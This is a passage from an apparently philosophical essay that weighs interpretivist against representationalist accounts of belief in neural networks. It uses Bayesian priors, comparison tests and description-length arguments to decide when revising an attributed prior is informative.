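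An interpretivist can count a network's responses to changed conditions as part of its behaviour. On this view, the coin predictors that behave differently in a longer game always had different dispositions, which the shorter game did not reveal. An interpretivist can also count how a system relearns. The counting machine and the merged table of 210 nodes respond identically throughout a twenty-toss game, but when the reward changes, the table needs 210 new entries and the counting machine needs one new rule. Interpretivists can therefore distinguish the two machines only if they consider learning as well as behaviour with fixed weights.

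Representationalists reply that internal states explain why a system has the dispositions it has. Someone who had inspected the coin predictors could have predicted which ones would fail on the twenty-first toss. An interpretivist can accept the inspection as evidence of what the machines would do without treating their internal states as part of what belief is. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also supports the interpretivist, because one can use it to predict which prior a network will act on without examining the network's weights. But the formula depends on how complex each solution is for the network, and Carroll and colleagues point out that their own measure of complexity depends on the architecture. Even an account based on rationality may therefore draw on some knowledge of the mechanism.

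The interpretivist can also revise the attributed prior when a prediction fails. According to *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, critics of Bayesian psychology complain that this makes its explanations "just-so stories". The usual reply is that Bayesian theory is a framework for building models, and only the individual models have to be testable. That reply helps only if researchers at some point stop adjusting a model and let it fail. Maloney and Zhang say that in many applications of Bayesian methods to perception, researchers fit the model after the data are in. They propose a *comparison test*, in which researchers estimate a person's prior about the same thing in two different experiments. Someone can use Bayesian inference with a wrong prior, but finding two incompatible priors would be a serious reason to doubt that they use it.

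Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, limited their model's flexibility in advance and found that people performed 18.1 per cent below the optimum in a visual search task. Lin and colleagues' transfer score follows a similar principle. Each person may have an inaccurate prior, but the same prior must predict how that person responds to a new combination.

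The number of bits an attribution saves in describing a network's outputs gives a rough limit on how far to revise it. Replacing the coin predictor's uniform prior with Beta(10,10) changes only two numbers in the description and yields new predictions for many sequences, so the revision is informative if those predictions hold. If each sequence instead requires its own exception, an interpreter who keeps adding exceptions is writing out the lookup table. At ten bits per output, an exception that takes forty bits to state is shorter than listing the outputs it corrects only if it corrects more than four.

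The broad prior attributed to Raventós and colleagues' networks easily passes this test. Specifying a prior confined to the 32,768 training tasks requires 262,144 coefficients, while specifying the normal distribution requires only a mean and a variance. The revised attribution is therefore shorter, and it also predicts what the networks do on tasks outside the training set. By contrast, a special prior for Mohammadpour and Franke's held-out contexts would only restate an error that the networks' mechanism already explains.
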